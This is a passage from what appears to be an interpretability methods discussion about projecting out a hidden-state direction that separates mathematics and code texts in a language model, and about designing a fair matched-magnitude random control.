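This puts every text at the same position along $u$ and leaves the rest of its hidden state unchanged. Removing a random direction would be a poor control because it would hardly change the hidden state. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction contains on average only 1/4,096 of a vector's squared length. A fairer control would move each hidden state as far as the real intervention does, but in a random direction.

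The researcher would have to make the change at every token, because attention could otherwise bring the domain information back from earlier positions. Later layers might also rebuild the difference from other dimensions, so the researcher may have to repeat the correction after each of them. If performance on mathematics and code then matched the control, the difference between the averages would be visible but largely unused from that layer on. If both got worse by more than the control, the model would depend on the difference, though not necessarily for anything to do with subject matter. The model might simply be choosing the wrong notation, so the researcher would need to check whether the errors were in the reasoning or only in the form of the answer.
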